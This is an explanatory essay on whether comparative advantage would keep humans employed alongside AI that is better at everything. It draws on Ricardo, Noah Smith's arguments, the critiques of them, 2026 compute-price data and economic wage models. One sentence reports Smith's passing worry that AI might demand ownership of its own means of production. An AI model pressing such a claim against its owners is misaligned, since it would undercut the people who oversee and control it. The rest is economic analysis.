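# Would comparative advantage keep humans employed if AI were better at everything?

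## The argument: comparative advantage and limited computing power

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two producers can both gain by dividing work between them, even when one is better at all of it. Economists have used it for two centuries to explain why rich and poor countries trade, and some have recently applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which AI companies are trying to build. AGI here means AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. These economists disagree with the many people who expect AGI to leave humans with nothing to sell. They argue that being worse at everything does not by itself put anyone out of work, because computing power is limited and its owners would put it to its most valuable uses and leave the rest to people.

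The best-known statement of this view is a blog post that the economics writer Noah Smith published in March 2024. It is based on David Ricardo's 1817 numerical example of comparative advantage.

### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The arithmetic comes from the British economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Ricardo supposed that England needs 100 men for a year to make some quantity of cloth, and 120 men for a year to make some quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine.

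| | Men needed for the cloth | Men needed for the wine | Wine given up to make the cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 100/120, or about 0.83 units |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 90/80, or about 1.13 units |

Portugal has an *absolute advantage* in both goods, meaning it can produce more of either than England can from the same inputs. The first two columns alone show no reason for Portugal to buy anything from England.

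The last column shows why it does. The ninety Portuguese who spend a year making a unit of cloth could have made 1.13 units of wine instead. That lost wine is the *opportunity cost* of the cloth, the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by using a resource in a particular way. In England, the opportunity cost of a unit of cloth is only 0.83 units of wine. England therefore has a *comparative advantage* in cloth, meaning it can produce cloth at a lower opportunity cost than Portugal, even though it is worse at making cloth in absolute terms. Inverting the ratios gives the opportunity cost of wine, which is lower in Portugal, so Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine. Even a country that is worse at making both goods has a comparative advantage in one of them, unless the opportunity costs are the same in both countries, in which case neither gains from trade.

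Suppose that each country wants one unit of each good. Without trade, England uses 220 men and Portugal 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they trade one unit of cloth for one of wine, England needs 200 men and Portugal 160. Trade saves England the labor of 20 men and Portugal that of 10, even though neither country has become more productive at making either good.

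(Whether Ricardo meant all this is another matter. Morales Meoqui (2023) argues that later economists read it into the text, and that Ricardo wanted the four numbers only to show that labor does not set the relative value of goods made in different countries. The textbook arithmetic is sound whoever deserves the credit.)

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

*The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff, 2007) sets out the assumptions of the modern version of the model. Labor is the only input, and each country has a fixed supply of it. Workers can switch industries but cannot leave the country. Markets are competitive. Trade is voluntary, so a country that dislikes the terms can go back to making both goods for itself.

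Ricardo acknowledged that his argument depends on capital and labor staying in their own countries. If they could move freely from England to Portugal, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would be better off if Portugal made both the cloth and the wine. He thought that distrust of foreign governments and attachment to home would keep most capital in England. It is less obvious what would keep capital in businesses that employ people if businesses that run computers earned higher returns.

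The principle implies much less about wages than people tend to assume. If the English wage is ω times the Portuguese wage, English cloth undersells Portuguese cloth only if 100ω is less than 90, and Portuguese wine undersells English wine only if 80 is less than 120ω, so ω has to lie between 2/3 and 9/10. *Putting Ricardo to Work* (Eaton and Kortum, 2012) derives this range and points out that Ricardo, by making Portugal better at both goods, "doomed English workers to a lower wage in order to be employed."

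The size of the wage gap depends on the size of the absolute advantage. If the Portuguese were a hundred times more productive, they would need 0.9 men for the cloth and 0.8 for the wine. Every opportunity cost would stay the same, and England would still specialize in cloth. But the English wage would have to lie between 0.67% and 0.9% of the Portuguese wage. It could not be higher because nobody in Portugal would pay more for English cloth than it would cost to make the cloth at home.

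In this example, the English can still make as much cloth and wine for themselves as they ever could, so their living standard cannot fall below what that provides. They have this protection because labor is the only input. An English weaver who also needed land or fuel, and had to outbid the Portuguese for it, would lose that protection.

Even without that complication, a country can lose when its trading partner becomes more productive. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, gives an example in which trade with China at first doubles American income per head, from 0.5 to 1.0 on his index. China then becomes sixteen times as productive in the good that America has been exporting. The two countries' opportunity costs are now equal, so trade stops and American income falls back to 0.5 for as long as the new technology lasts. No American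 is out of work in the long run, but only because Samuelson assumes that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one.

Ricardo himself did not treat the gains from trade as a protection against machines. In a chapter he added to his book in 1821, he withdrew his earlier opinion that machinery benefits all classes and called its substitution for human labor "often very injurious" to workers. In his example, a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages puts half his men to work building a machine. Afterwards he has £5,500 a year for wages, and his profit is still £2,000.

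### From the secretary to the data center

The principle applies to individuals as well as countries. In a footnote, Ricardo describes two men who can both make shoes and hats. One of them is better at both, by a fifth in hats and a third in shoes, and both men gain if he makes only shoes and the other makes hats.

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) begins with a newer version of this footnote, which Smith traces back to Samuelson through Greg Mankiw's economics textbook. A venture capitalist called Marc types faster than any secretary, but he still pays one to type for him because that leaves him more time to close deals.

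The only thing stopping Marc from doing both jobs is that there is one of him, with a limited number of hours in his day. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit that applies to one producer but not the other. This is the step in the argument that matters most for AI. If Marc could copy himself for a few cents, one copy would do the typing and the secretary would have to compete with it on price.

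Copying software costs almost nothing, but each running copy of an AI system needs *compute*, the computing power supplied by chips and data centers. The world has a finite amount of compute at any given moment, and human brains and muscles use none of it. Smith argues that compute therefore limits AI as the length of the day limits Marc. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* likewise compares humans' limited time with machines' limited compute.

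In Smith's hypothetical example, one unit of compute produces $1,000 of value by working as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same unit could produce $2,000 in that hour by doing electrical engineering. Using it as a doctor therefore has an opportunity cost of $2,000, for a net loss of $1,000. The human gives up very little by working as a doctor, since Smith assumes that anything else she could do is worth much less. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, but less than $1,200 if the AI sees the patient and the human does something else.

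Bidding produces this outcome without anyone having to plan it. Engineering firms will pay up to $2,000 for the hour of compute, but the clinic can make only $1,000 from it, so the firms outbid the clinic and the clinic hires the human.

The argument is logically correct, and pointing out that the AI is a better doctor doesn't refute it. But it depends on the $2,000 figure, which has to be the value of the *next* unit of compute. That value holds only while engineering work worth that much remains undone. Suppose the world builds enough compute to finish all of that work, and the best remaining use of another unit is worth $500. Compute then rents for $500 an hour. If five of the human's appointments are worth one of the AI's, she can charge at most a fifth of that, or $100. If compute falls to $50, she can charge at most $10, even though she still has a job and her skill and comparative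 advantage are unchanged. Readers raised this point with Smith, who answered that a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for compute, so the opportunity cost of diverting it to lesser tasks stays high.

### What Smith claims

The post makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. Smith accepts that AI may become better than humans at every conceivable task, and he does not look for a human specialty that machines can never learn. He still thinks it is possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people in that world will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. He cautions in a subheading that "possible" does not mean "guaranteed".

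Smith's case for *good* pay also depends on rich customers. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, people would not think twice about paying $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. That may be true, but the high pay would come from the customers' wealth rather than from comparative advantage. The ceiling from the cloth example still applies. Unless people prefer human doctors as such, even a very rich patient has no reason to pay more for a human than the same care would cost from a machine. If an hour of compute can replace five human appointments, a human appointment can command $2,000 only if compute costs at least $10,000 an hour.

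Smith acknowledges that energy is the weakest part of his argument. Humans do not need compute, but both they and AI need energy. He concedes that if more energy were all it took to make more compute, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or even food. Ricardo described something similar in 1821. In his example, a farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them would yield more if he fed it to horses. He replaces those men with horses, and the men are worse off unless his income grows enough to employ them too.

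Smith gives two reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Governments would probably tax AI's owners or limit the resources they can use. Compute also has bottlenecks of its own. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the same period, so he infers that something other than energy must be making compute expensive. This is reasonable, but the argument depends on the bottleneck lasting, and it may not exist in twenty years.

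He also lists dangers that would remain even if he is right about jobs. One is inequality. Doctors and hairdressers may take little comfort in a 10% raise if a handful of people who own the chips and the models become quadrillionaires. Another is that comparative advantage can shift faster than people can retrain. Smith imagines medicine passing from humans to AI and back within ten years, by which time the medical schools have declined. The last is that AI might successfully demand ownership of its own means of production, whereas Smith assumes throughout the post that humans own the AI and therefore receive the profits.

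### The 2026 clarification

In 2026 Smith republished the post with a new preface, because most readers thought he had said that humans will definitely keep well-paid jobs. He writes in the preface that humans might keep good jobs *if* something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting humans. He gives two examples, a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centers may use, and says that both amount to a restriction on data centers. He now favors laws to ensure that AI never takes too much of the energy and land that people need, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

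This is a bigger change than the word "clarification" suggests. In 2024 Smith attributed the scarcity of compute mainly to the difficulty of making chips, and left open whether governments would need to act. By 2026 he wanted the law to help keep AI scarce. The preface also says that, given such limits, comparative advantage "will make sure humans still have good jobs". Ricardo's arithmetic doesn't guarantee that. In his example the English have work, but their wage could be between 2/3 and 9/10 of the Portuguese wage, or less than 1% of it, depending on the numbers used.

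Smith sounded more cautious in *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction* (2026), a podcast interview with the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin. When they introduced him as an optimist about employment, he replied that he was "pretty uncertain" about it. His optimism was about redistribution. He expects that as long as humans control what AI produces, they will find ways to share it that give everyone a good life.

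That answers a different question from the one about the doctor, and arguments on this subject often go wrong by switching between questions. The first question is whether humans would have any work at all. Comparative advantage is most useful here, provided that AI stays limited in a way that humans are not and that wages can fall as far as necessary.

Ricardo's principle does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. In a competitive market, an input earns its *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of it, and the marginal product of human work could fall below the *subsistence wage*, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* makes this objection, arguing that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of their present wages.

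Whether people would live well depends only partly on wages. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* raises the possibility that the market wage for much human labor falls below subsistence, or below the cost of a good life in a very rich economy, and suggests that people may then need income other than pay. A doctor charging $10 an appointment might not earn enough to cover rent and food. Someone who owned shares in the data centers, or received a government payment out of their profits, could live very comfortably without a job.

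## Evidence from prices: is computing power scarce enough?

The doctor's pay in Smith's example depends on the price of compute, so the argument can be checked against actual prices. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz did this in March 2024, the month Smith's post came out. He accepted Smith's logic but called the numbers absurd.

### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz agrees that a tight enough limit on compute would protect human jobs. Smith measures compute in gigaflops, or billions of arithmetic operations. Mowshowitz writes that humans would keep working as doctors if a gigaflop sold for nearly $2,000.

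He doubts that the limit would be nearly that tight, because anyone with spare chips can run another copy of an AI, and manufacturers can make more chips. Humans therefore keep paid work only if demand makes compute so expensive that a person can live on what it costs to have an AI do the same work.

He put the price of a gigaflop at about three cents, roughly one 67,000th of Smith's $2,000. He added that most people could not afford a phone or a computer if the price of compute rose by anything close to that factor.

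The 67,000 figure is only illustrative. Smith chose the gigaflop as a toy unit, and a single current AI chip performs more than a million gigaflops every second. Mowshowitz's three cents also looks like the price of buying hardware that runs at a gigaflop per second, while Smith's $2,000 pays for an hour of use. The comparison shows that compute would have to get much more expensive, but not by how much.

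Mowshowitz gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, had just announced its Blackwell generation and claimed that large clusters of the new chips would be 25 times as power-efficient as their predecessors, so he did not expect the cost of power to keep AI scarce. Algorithms and hardware also improve every year. In the world Smith imagines, AI could do the research behind those improvements, and whoever used it to make compute cheaper would earn a great deal of money. Mowshowitz allows that a hard limit, such as a vital element running out or a government cap, might keep compute scarce, but he objects to treating that possibility as a reason not to worry.

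### What the doctor could charge

By Smith's figures, one AI appointment is worth five of the human doctor's. If patients care only about the quality of the care and a unit of compute costs *p*, the doctor can charge at most *p*/5. Patients also won't pay more than the $200 her appointment is worth, so her maximum is the smaller of $200 and *p*/5.

| Price of a unit of compute (*p*) | *p*/5 | Most the human can charge |
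|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |
| $0.03 | $0.006 | less than one cent |

The price of compute matters to her only below $1,000 a unit, where her maximum pay falls in proportion to it. Better AI has the same effect as cheaper compute. If the machine's appointment were worth fifty of hers, compute would have to cost at least $10,000 a unit for her to keep charging $200.

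### Smith's two replies

Smith answered the objection about cheap compute in an update to his post, writing that "there is no amount of physical abundance that will make comparative advantage irrelevant". He argued that more AI makes society richer and that the extra spending drives up the price of AI's most productive uses, however little the chips cost to make.

This is right about comparative advantage, but it does not settle the pay. An opportunity cost of three cents is still an opportunity cost.

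Greater wealth also may not make compute expensive, because people generally fill the best uses first, leaving less valuable ones for each additional unit. One of Smith's readers gave the example of stock trading. If an AI trader earns $1,000 an hour, its owner will run more of them, but a billion couldn't all earn that much because there isn't a trillion dollars an hour of trading profit available. Owners would move on to the next-best use, and eventually to medicine. Compute would therefore stay expensive only if valuable new uses appeared as fast as new chips.

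Smith's other reply is Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But a more expensive factory can still make computation cheaper if it produces enough additional computing power, and that is roughly what has happened. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that hardware performance per dollar grows by about 30% a year. At that rate, it nearly triples in four years.

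The blogger Steve Newman pressed Smith on this in an email exchange in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman imagines a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth and so would surely put every spare resource into making more AI. A farm robot could instead clear land for a chip factory, and the electricity that lights homes could power its construction. On this view, the important opportunity cost of employing humans is the factory that doesn't get built because the resources went to feeding and housing them.

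Newman did not see how Rock's law would stop this, because the world could keep building the previous generation of factory even if the next one became too expensive to build. Smith agreed. When Newman asked whether investors would in the long run put their resources into turning more energy into compute, Smith replied, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations."

That is a large concession, because the case for high wages depends on the bottleneck lasting. The two men eventually agreed that people would have plenty of work if either nature or a law restricting data centers' energy use limited the amount of AI. Newman expected no serious natural limit. Without any limit, governments could still distribute the wealth, for instance by nationalizing natural resources and paying the proceeds to citizens. With neither a limit nor redistribution, many people could be destitute,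 though Smith added that this would also require AI to replace the full range of human skills.

### A race between supply and demand

Smith's case rests on demand for compute and Mowshowitz's on supply. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that each side is applying a well-tested economic principle and ignoring the other's. He first observes that when a population grows, the new workers find useful work and wages hold up. If AGI can do whatever an ambitious person can, including starting companies, it too should keep finding valuable work, and the price of the chips, electricity and robots it uses should stay high.

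The other principle is that when demand for a product rises, manufacturers make more of it and learn to make it more cheaply. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive until someone built more sock factories, and then the price would come back down. AGI runs on manufactured goods, so by this reasoning its price should fall.

The market for socks settles once the new factories open. The market for AGI would not settle this way, because each extra batch of chips does work that creates new demand, and each rise in demand makes it profitable to build more chips. The supply and demand curves would both keep moving to the right, and the price at any moment would depend on which was moving faster. Byrnes complains that people in this debate tend to assume the answer. The fact that AI creates new uses for itself does not show that demand will grow faster than the supply of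 chips.

If both principles hold, the economy would more than double every year, which contradicts a third rule of thumb, that economies don't grow that fast. Byrnes accepts the explosive growth. He doesn't predict how the race will end in the body of the essay, but in a footnote he guesses that running a superhuman AGI would cost well under ten cents an hour at the prices of the time. A human who did the same work at the same speed could charge no more than that.

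### Chip rents in 2026

So far, the supply of computing power has not clearly outpaced demand. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that rents for GPUs, the processors that run most AI, rose during 2026. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives figures for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. The index maker Ornn put its rent at $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. Another index maker, SemiAnalysis, reported a rise from $5.52 to $6.62.

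A buyer who had read only Mowshowitz in 2024 might not have expected this. Byrnes's figure of ten cents also looks low, unless one chip can do the work of dozens of people at once.

Supply shows signs of catching up. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspect that some AI companies signed up for more computing power than they could use. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has handed chips back and SpaceX has cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

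Some of this probably comes from new limits on Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, which pushed capacity back onto the market elsewhere. Сизов quotes the head of one cloud company, who estimated the returning capacity at perhaps a gigawatt and thought that was too little to cause a severe glut. Ornn saw a small, one-time dip. The reports of a glut and the rising indexes are hard to reconcile fully, and a few weeks of either would be poor evidence about a world with AGI.

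Goldman Sachs estimates that construction tied to data centers accounts for 319,000 American jobs above trend (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). Phillips expects rising borrowing costs and political resistance to new sites to make AI more expensive to provide. That resistance is partly about electricity. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills that they blamed on data centers.

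However, electricity is a small part of the cost of renting a chip. A B200 draws about a kilowatt. If cooling and the rest of the server use another kilowatt, then at ten cents a kilowatt-hour the power costs 20 cents an hour, or about 2% of Ornn's price. Doubling the price of electricity would hurt households near a data center far more than the chip's renter. This supports Smith's view that something other than energy makes compute scarce at present. It also means that expensive power would do little to price AI out of human jobs.

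### How tasks get cheaper while chips stay scarce

Someone choosing between a human and an AI cares about the cost of getting the job done, not the hourly rent of a chip. For the AI, that cost is the hourly rent multiplied by the hours of chip time the job takes, and those hours have been falling very fast.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. For leading models, that cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* reports steeper declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest declines are recent, and Epoch AI is unsure whether they will last.

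Better algorithms account for much of this. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, to remove the effect of competition on prices. After they also removed the fall in hardware prices, they found a threefold improvement each year. The estimate is rough. For the science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 6.75.

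If the same job needs a third as much chip time each year, the rent on a given chip has to triple every year to keep the cost of the job constant. Ornn's index rose 40% in three months, which would be nearly a fourfold rise if it somehow continued for a year. SemiAnalysis's index rose 20%, which would be a doubling. For that quarter, rents rose fast enough to offset the gains from better algorithms on Ornn's index, but not on SemiAnalysis's.

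Phillips reports that over 2026 as a whole, the price of tokens, the fragments of text AI companies charge for, plunged while rents rose. He attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and thinks AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge, so some of the fall may not last.

The fall in token prices is a fairly direct test of Smith's reply about abundance. When a chip can do three times as many jobs, its rent will triple if the extra jobs are worth as much as the old ones. If they are worth less, the rent rises by less and each job gets cheaper. AI use has surged as prices have fallen, a pattern the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons found with coal. But Phillips points out that spending on AI has slowed sharply, and Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the heaviest users were slowing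 their spending the fastest. Smith's reply requires demand for AI to grow enough to hold up the price of each job, which has not happened so far.

Gundlach and colleagues also found a trend in Smith's favor. Running the most advanced models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning. People keep finding demanding new uses for compute, much as Smith predicted. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* addresses a related worry, that AI will remain costly because users pay for it every time they run it. It argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of any given level of ability soon drops.

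Those demanding uses do not necessarily protect workers who do easier jobs. Suppose a chip can earn $1,000 an hour in its best use and needs one second to do an older task. Using the chip for that task costs its owner about 28 cents in lost earnings, so a human can charge no more than that for the same task, however valuable the chip is. Smith's example leaves out this possibility because its AI doctor always needs a whole unit of compute for a whole hour.

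Some highly skilled work is already this cheap. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. Even if the price war has pushed that figure to a tenth of the true cost, each calculation still costs under $30 on average, for what may be a day of an expert's work. Physicists also decide which calculations are worth doing, which the test did not cover, but a physicist who offered only the calculations would have trouble making a living.

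### Why employment figures can't settle it yet

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. This does not show that comparative advantage keeps people employed, because the argument is about AI that is better than people at everything, and no such AI exists. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in the year to November 2026. Anthropic reported the higher score for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

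AI still fails at more than half of such projects, so people can earn a living from the work it does badly, and wages do not yet depend on compute being scarce. Mowshowitz expected this, writing in 2024 that economists who foresaw little disruption were essentially right about the short term.

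## Evidence from economic models: what would human work pay?

No economy yet has AI that does everything better than people, so economists use models to work out how it would affect wages. Most of these models treat production as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary. Machines can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest.

### While some tasks still need people

In an economy like that, people can gain a lot from automation. When machines make some things cheap, spending shifts toward the things machines can't do, and the people who do them earn more even if they work no faster. Economists call this Baumol's effect, after William Baumol, who used it in the 1960s to explain why live music keeps getting more expensive. A Beethoven quartet still takes four players as long to perform as in Beethoven's day, but whoever hires them now has to compete for workers with industries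 that have become far more productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". In their model, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even unlimited output of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of the rest. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, GDP would be multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and suppose cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would then raise GDP by less than a fifth.

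The same formula implies a large raise for everyone else. The automated third now costs nothing, so the workers and machines that do the other two-thirds take in the whole of a slightly larger GDP, and their income goes up by almost 80%. (The raise per worker would shrink as people who had lost cognitive jobs moved into the remaining work.)

How long this lasts depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. In this model, wages eventually make up all of national income if a few percent of tasks stay human forever, but none of it if machines can do everything. When Jones and Tonetti simulate AI as a continuation of past automation, growth follows almost the same path in both cases for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of healthy growth which outcome was coming. The dates are unreliable because the history of automation behind them comes from asking ChatGPT which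 tasks machines had taken over and when, a step that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

### When machines can do the last task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them and assumes that automation moves steadily up the ranking. Only people can do a task until automation reaches it. After that, workers and machines are *perfect substitutes* in the task, meaning that they replace each other at a fixed rate.

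In one example, the economy has ten units of machinery for each unit of labor, and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. As automation spreads, wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level, peaking when machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, wages have fallen about 85% from that peak.

Wages fall before the last task is automated because workers crowd into the shrinking set of jobs that still need a human. Eventually those jobs can't absorb everyone, and some people have to take work that machines also do. There they can earn only what it would cost to have a machine produce the same output, and competition lowers everyone else's pay to that level.

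Building more machines delays the collapse in wages, because it makes human labor relatively scarce. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and investment. If the hardest tasks are automated slowly enough, investment can stay ahead and wages can rise forever. But once machines can do everything, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before it is complete. The economy then grows at 18% a year while wages stay flat. When full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

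In the example with ten units of machinery, wages collapse only to the level they were at when machines could do nothing. That would be a disaster for someone used to earning seven times as much, but wages would still be above zero.

### Restrepo's wage formula

The model most directly relevant to Smith's argument comes from Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI arrives, that each job needs a fixed amount of compute once the algorithms have matured, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

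He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. He suggests this probably includes producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

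Restrepo proves that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, so only supplementary work can stay exclusively human. If people alone did one kind of bottleneck work, it would limit growth in everything else, because compute would keep growing while the number of people would not. The price of that work would then rise until it became profitable to use compute for it.

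This seems to contradict Ricardo, whose two countries divide the goods between them. Restrepo answers that the principle never required both countries to specialize. If Portugal were so large that England couldn't make all the cloth it wanted, Portugal would make cloth as well as wine, and English cloth would sell for whatever Portuguese cloth cost to make. In Ricardo's numbers, that puts the English wage at 9/10 of the Portuguese wage, the top of its possible range. AI is the large country here, and the human wage likewise goes to its ceiling:

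**wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker**

The formula generalizes the *p*/5 limit on what Smith's human doctor could charge. People who work on the same tasks as AI earn exactly the value of the compute they save, and they use whichever of their skills saves the most. People in jobs that only humans do earn less than the formula gives, because someone would automate those jobs if people cost more than the compute needed to replace them.

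### Three dollars an hour or three thousand

Restrepo cites estimates that the human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. If replacing a worker takes as much computation as the worker's brain does, and a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rents for an assumed $3 an hour, the formula gives a wage between $3 and $3,000 an hour. For full-time work, that is about $6,000 to $6 million a year, and people at the low end would be destitute by the standards of rich countries.

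The brain may also be the wrong benchmark, because AI doesn't have to work the way a brain does. GPT-6 Astra can do a physics calculation for under $3, so an expert who needs eight hours to do one can earn less than 40 cents an hour from such work. She would do better to switch to whatever work she can do that is hardest for a computer. That might not be anything she trained for. Korinek and Suh point out that walking over uneven ground takes a machine far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet.

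The other half of the formula, the price of compute, settles at a positive constant in Restrepo's model no matter how many chips the world builds. This is because he assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output, so there is always another equally valuable use for the next chip. Smith told his critics much the same thing, which Restrepo in effect assumes.

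Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question that premise in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo. People want different things as they get richer, and sometimes they have enough of what they wanted before. Minerals that AI can't replace may also limit growth. If extra compute became less valuable for any of these reasons, the wage in Restrepo's formula would fall too. Thompson and his colleagues also doubt that compute will grow as freely as Restrepo assumes, because improvements in chips have slowed. Slower growth in compute would delay Restrepo's end state, possibly for a long time, and people would meanwhile keep the jobs that were too expensive to automate.

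### Flat wages and a vanishing share

The wage stays at its cap while the economy grows as fast as compute does. The *labor share*, the fraction of national income paid as wages, therefore approaches zero, even if no one's pay falls. For example, if wages stay at $60,000 per person while national income rises from $90,000 to $9 million per person, the labor share falls from two-thirds to less than 1%.

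Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. Even on the lowest estimate, eight billion human brains together have about 8,000 times that capacity, so matching them would take many more chips. But he also cites an estimate that machines could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

Restrepo describes wages as capped, but an extension later in his paper implies that they could keep growing. In the extension, AI does scientific research, which makes all production more efficient. The productivity of the whole economy then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A worker's marginal product is multiplied by that productivity too, so wages should grow at the same rate. If compute grew by 30% a year and β were 3, wages would grow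 by 10% a year and output by 40%. The labor share would still vanish, but workers would get rich. Restrepo doesn't draw this conclusion about wages, though it follows from his equations. The conclusion depends on science never running out of useful discoveries.

### The no-AGI zone

Even without better science, Restrepo proves that AGI can't reduce total wages below what they were before it. Suppose a small, representative group of workers left the AGI economy for a separate zone and produced everything the old way. Their output there would be worth their old wages, while the rest of the economy would lose their marginal product, which equals their current wages. If their old wages were higher, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their current wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

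Restrepo's proof is elegant but more limited than it sounds. It concerns the sum of all wages, so a radiologist's pay can fall to almost nothing if a gardener's rises by enough. It also uses an economy with no compute as its starting point, while today's wages already reflect a great deal of automation. Thompson and colleagues say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's level of automation to full automation. Korinek and Suh's example shows how they could lose, with wages falling 85% from their peak. That fall is compatible with Restrepo's proof because it leaves wages no lower than they were with no automation.

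The most serious limitation, which Restrepo points out, is that the proof fails if production also requires scarce land or energy, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that even if it didn't, wages and the income from land and other scarce resources would together still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, leaving people who own none of these resources worse off.

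### Land, energy and subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, starts from the problem that Restrepo sets aside. Barnett writes the economy's output as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

where *A* is technology, *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. Barnett counts AGIs as labor. Investment can multiply *L* and *K* but not *W*, which stands for anything people can't make more of.

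Barnett doesn't choose values for the exponents, so this example uses 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. The wage is labor's marginal product, which here is 0.6 × *Y*/*L*, and the rent on land is 0.1 × *Y*/*W*. A thousandfold increase in the labor force has the following results:

| What changes | Wage | Rent on land | Land that a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor × 1,000 | falls 94% | × 63 | 1/1,000 as much |
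| Labor and capital × 1,000 | falls 50% | × 500 | 1/1,000 as much |
| Labor and capital × 1,000, technology × 2 | unchanged | × 1,000 | 1/1,000 as much |

The first row describes a world that can produce AGIs much faster than the factories and railroads they would work with. Barnett thinks this might happen for a while. In the second row capital keeps up, and the damage to wages is mild enough that a doubling of technology would make up for it. He therefore considers it plausible that wages will hold up or even rise for many years after AGI arrives.

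The last column is more worrying because wages buy a thousandth as much land in every row. In this formula, the ratio of wages to rents depends only on how much labor there is per acre, so better technology raises both equally. A person whose pay has kept up with the price of manufactured goods could still be unable to afford the land that grows her food, unless farming came to need far less of it. The AGIs' owners would have a more profitable use for the field and offer the landlord more, so the AGIs wouldn't need to take anything from her by force. Energy would work the same way if its supply were fixed.

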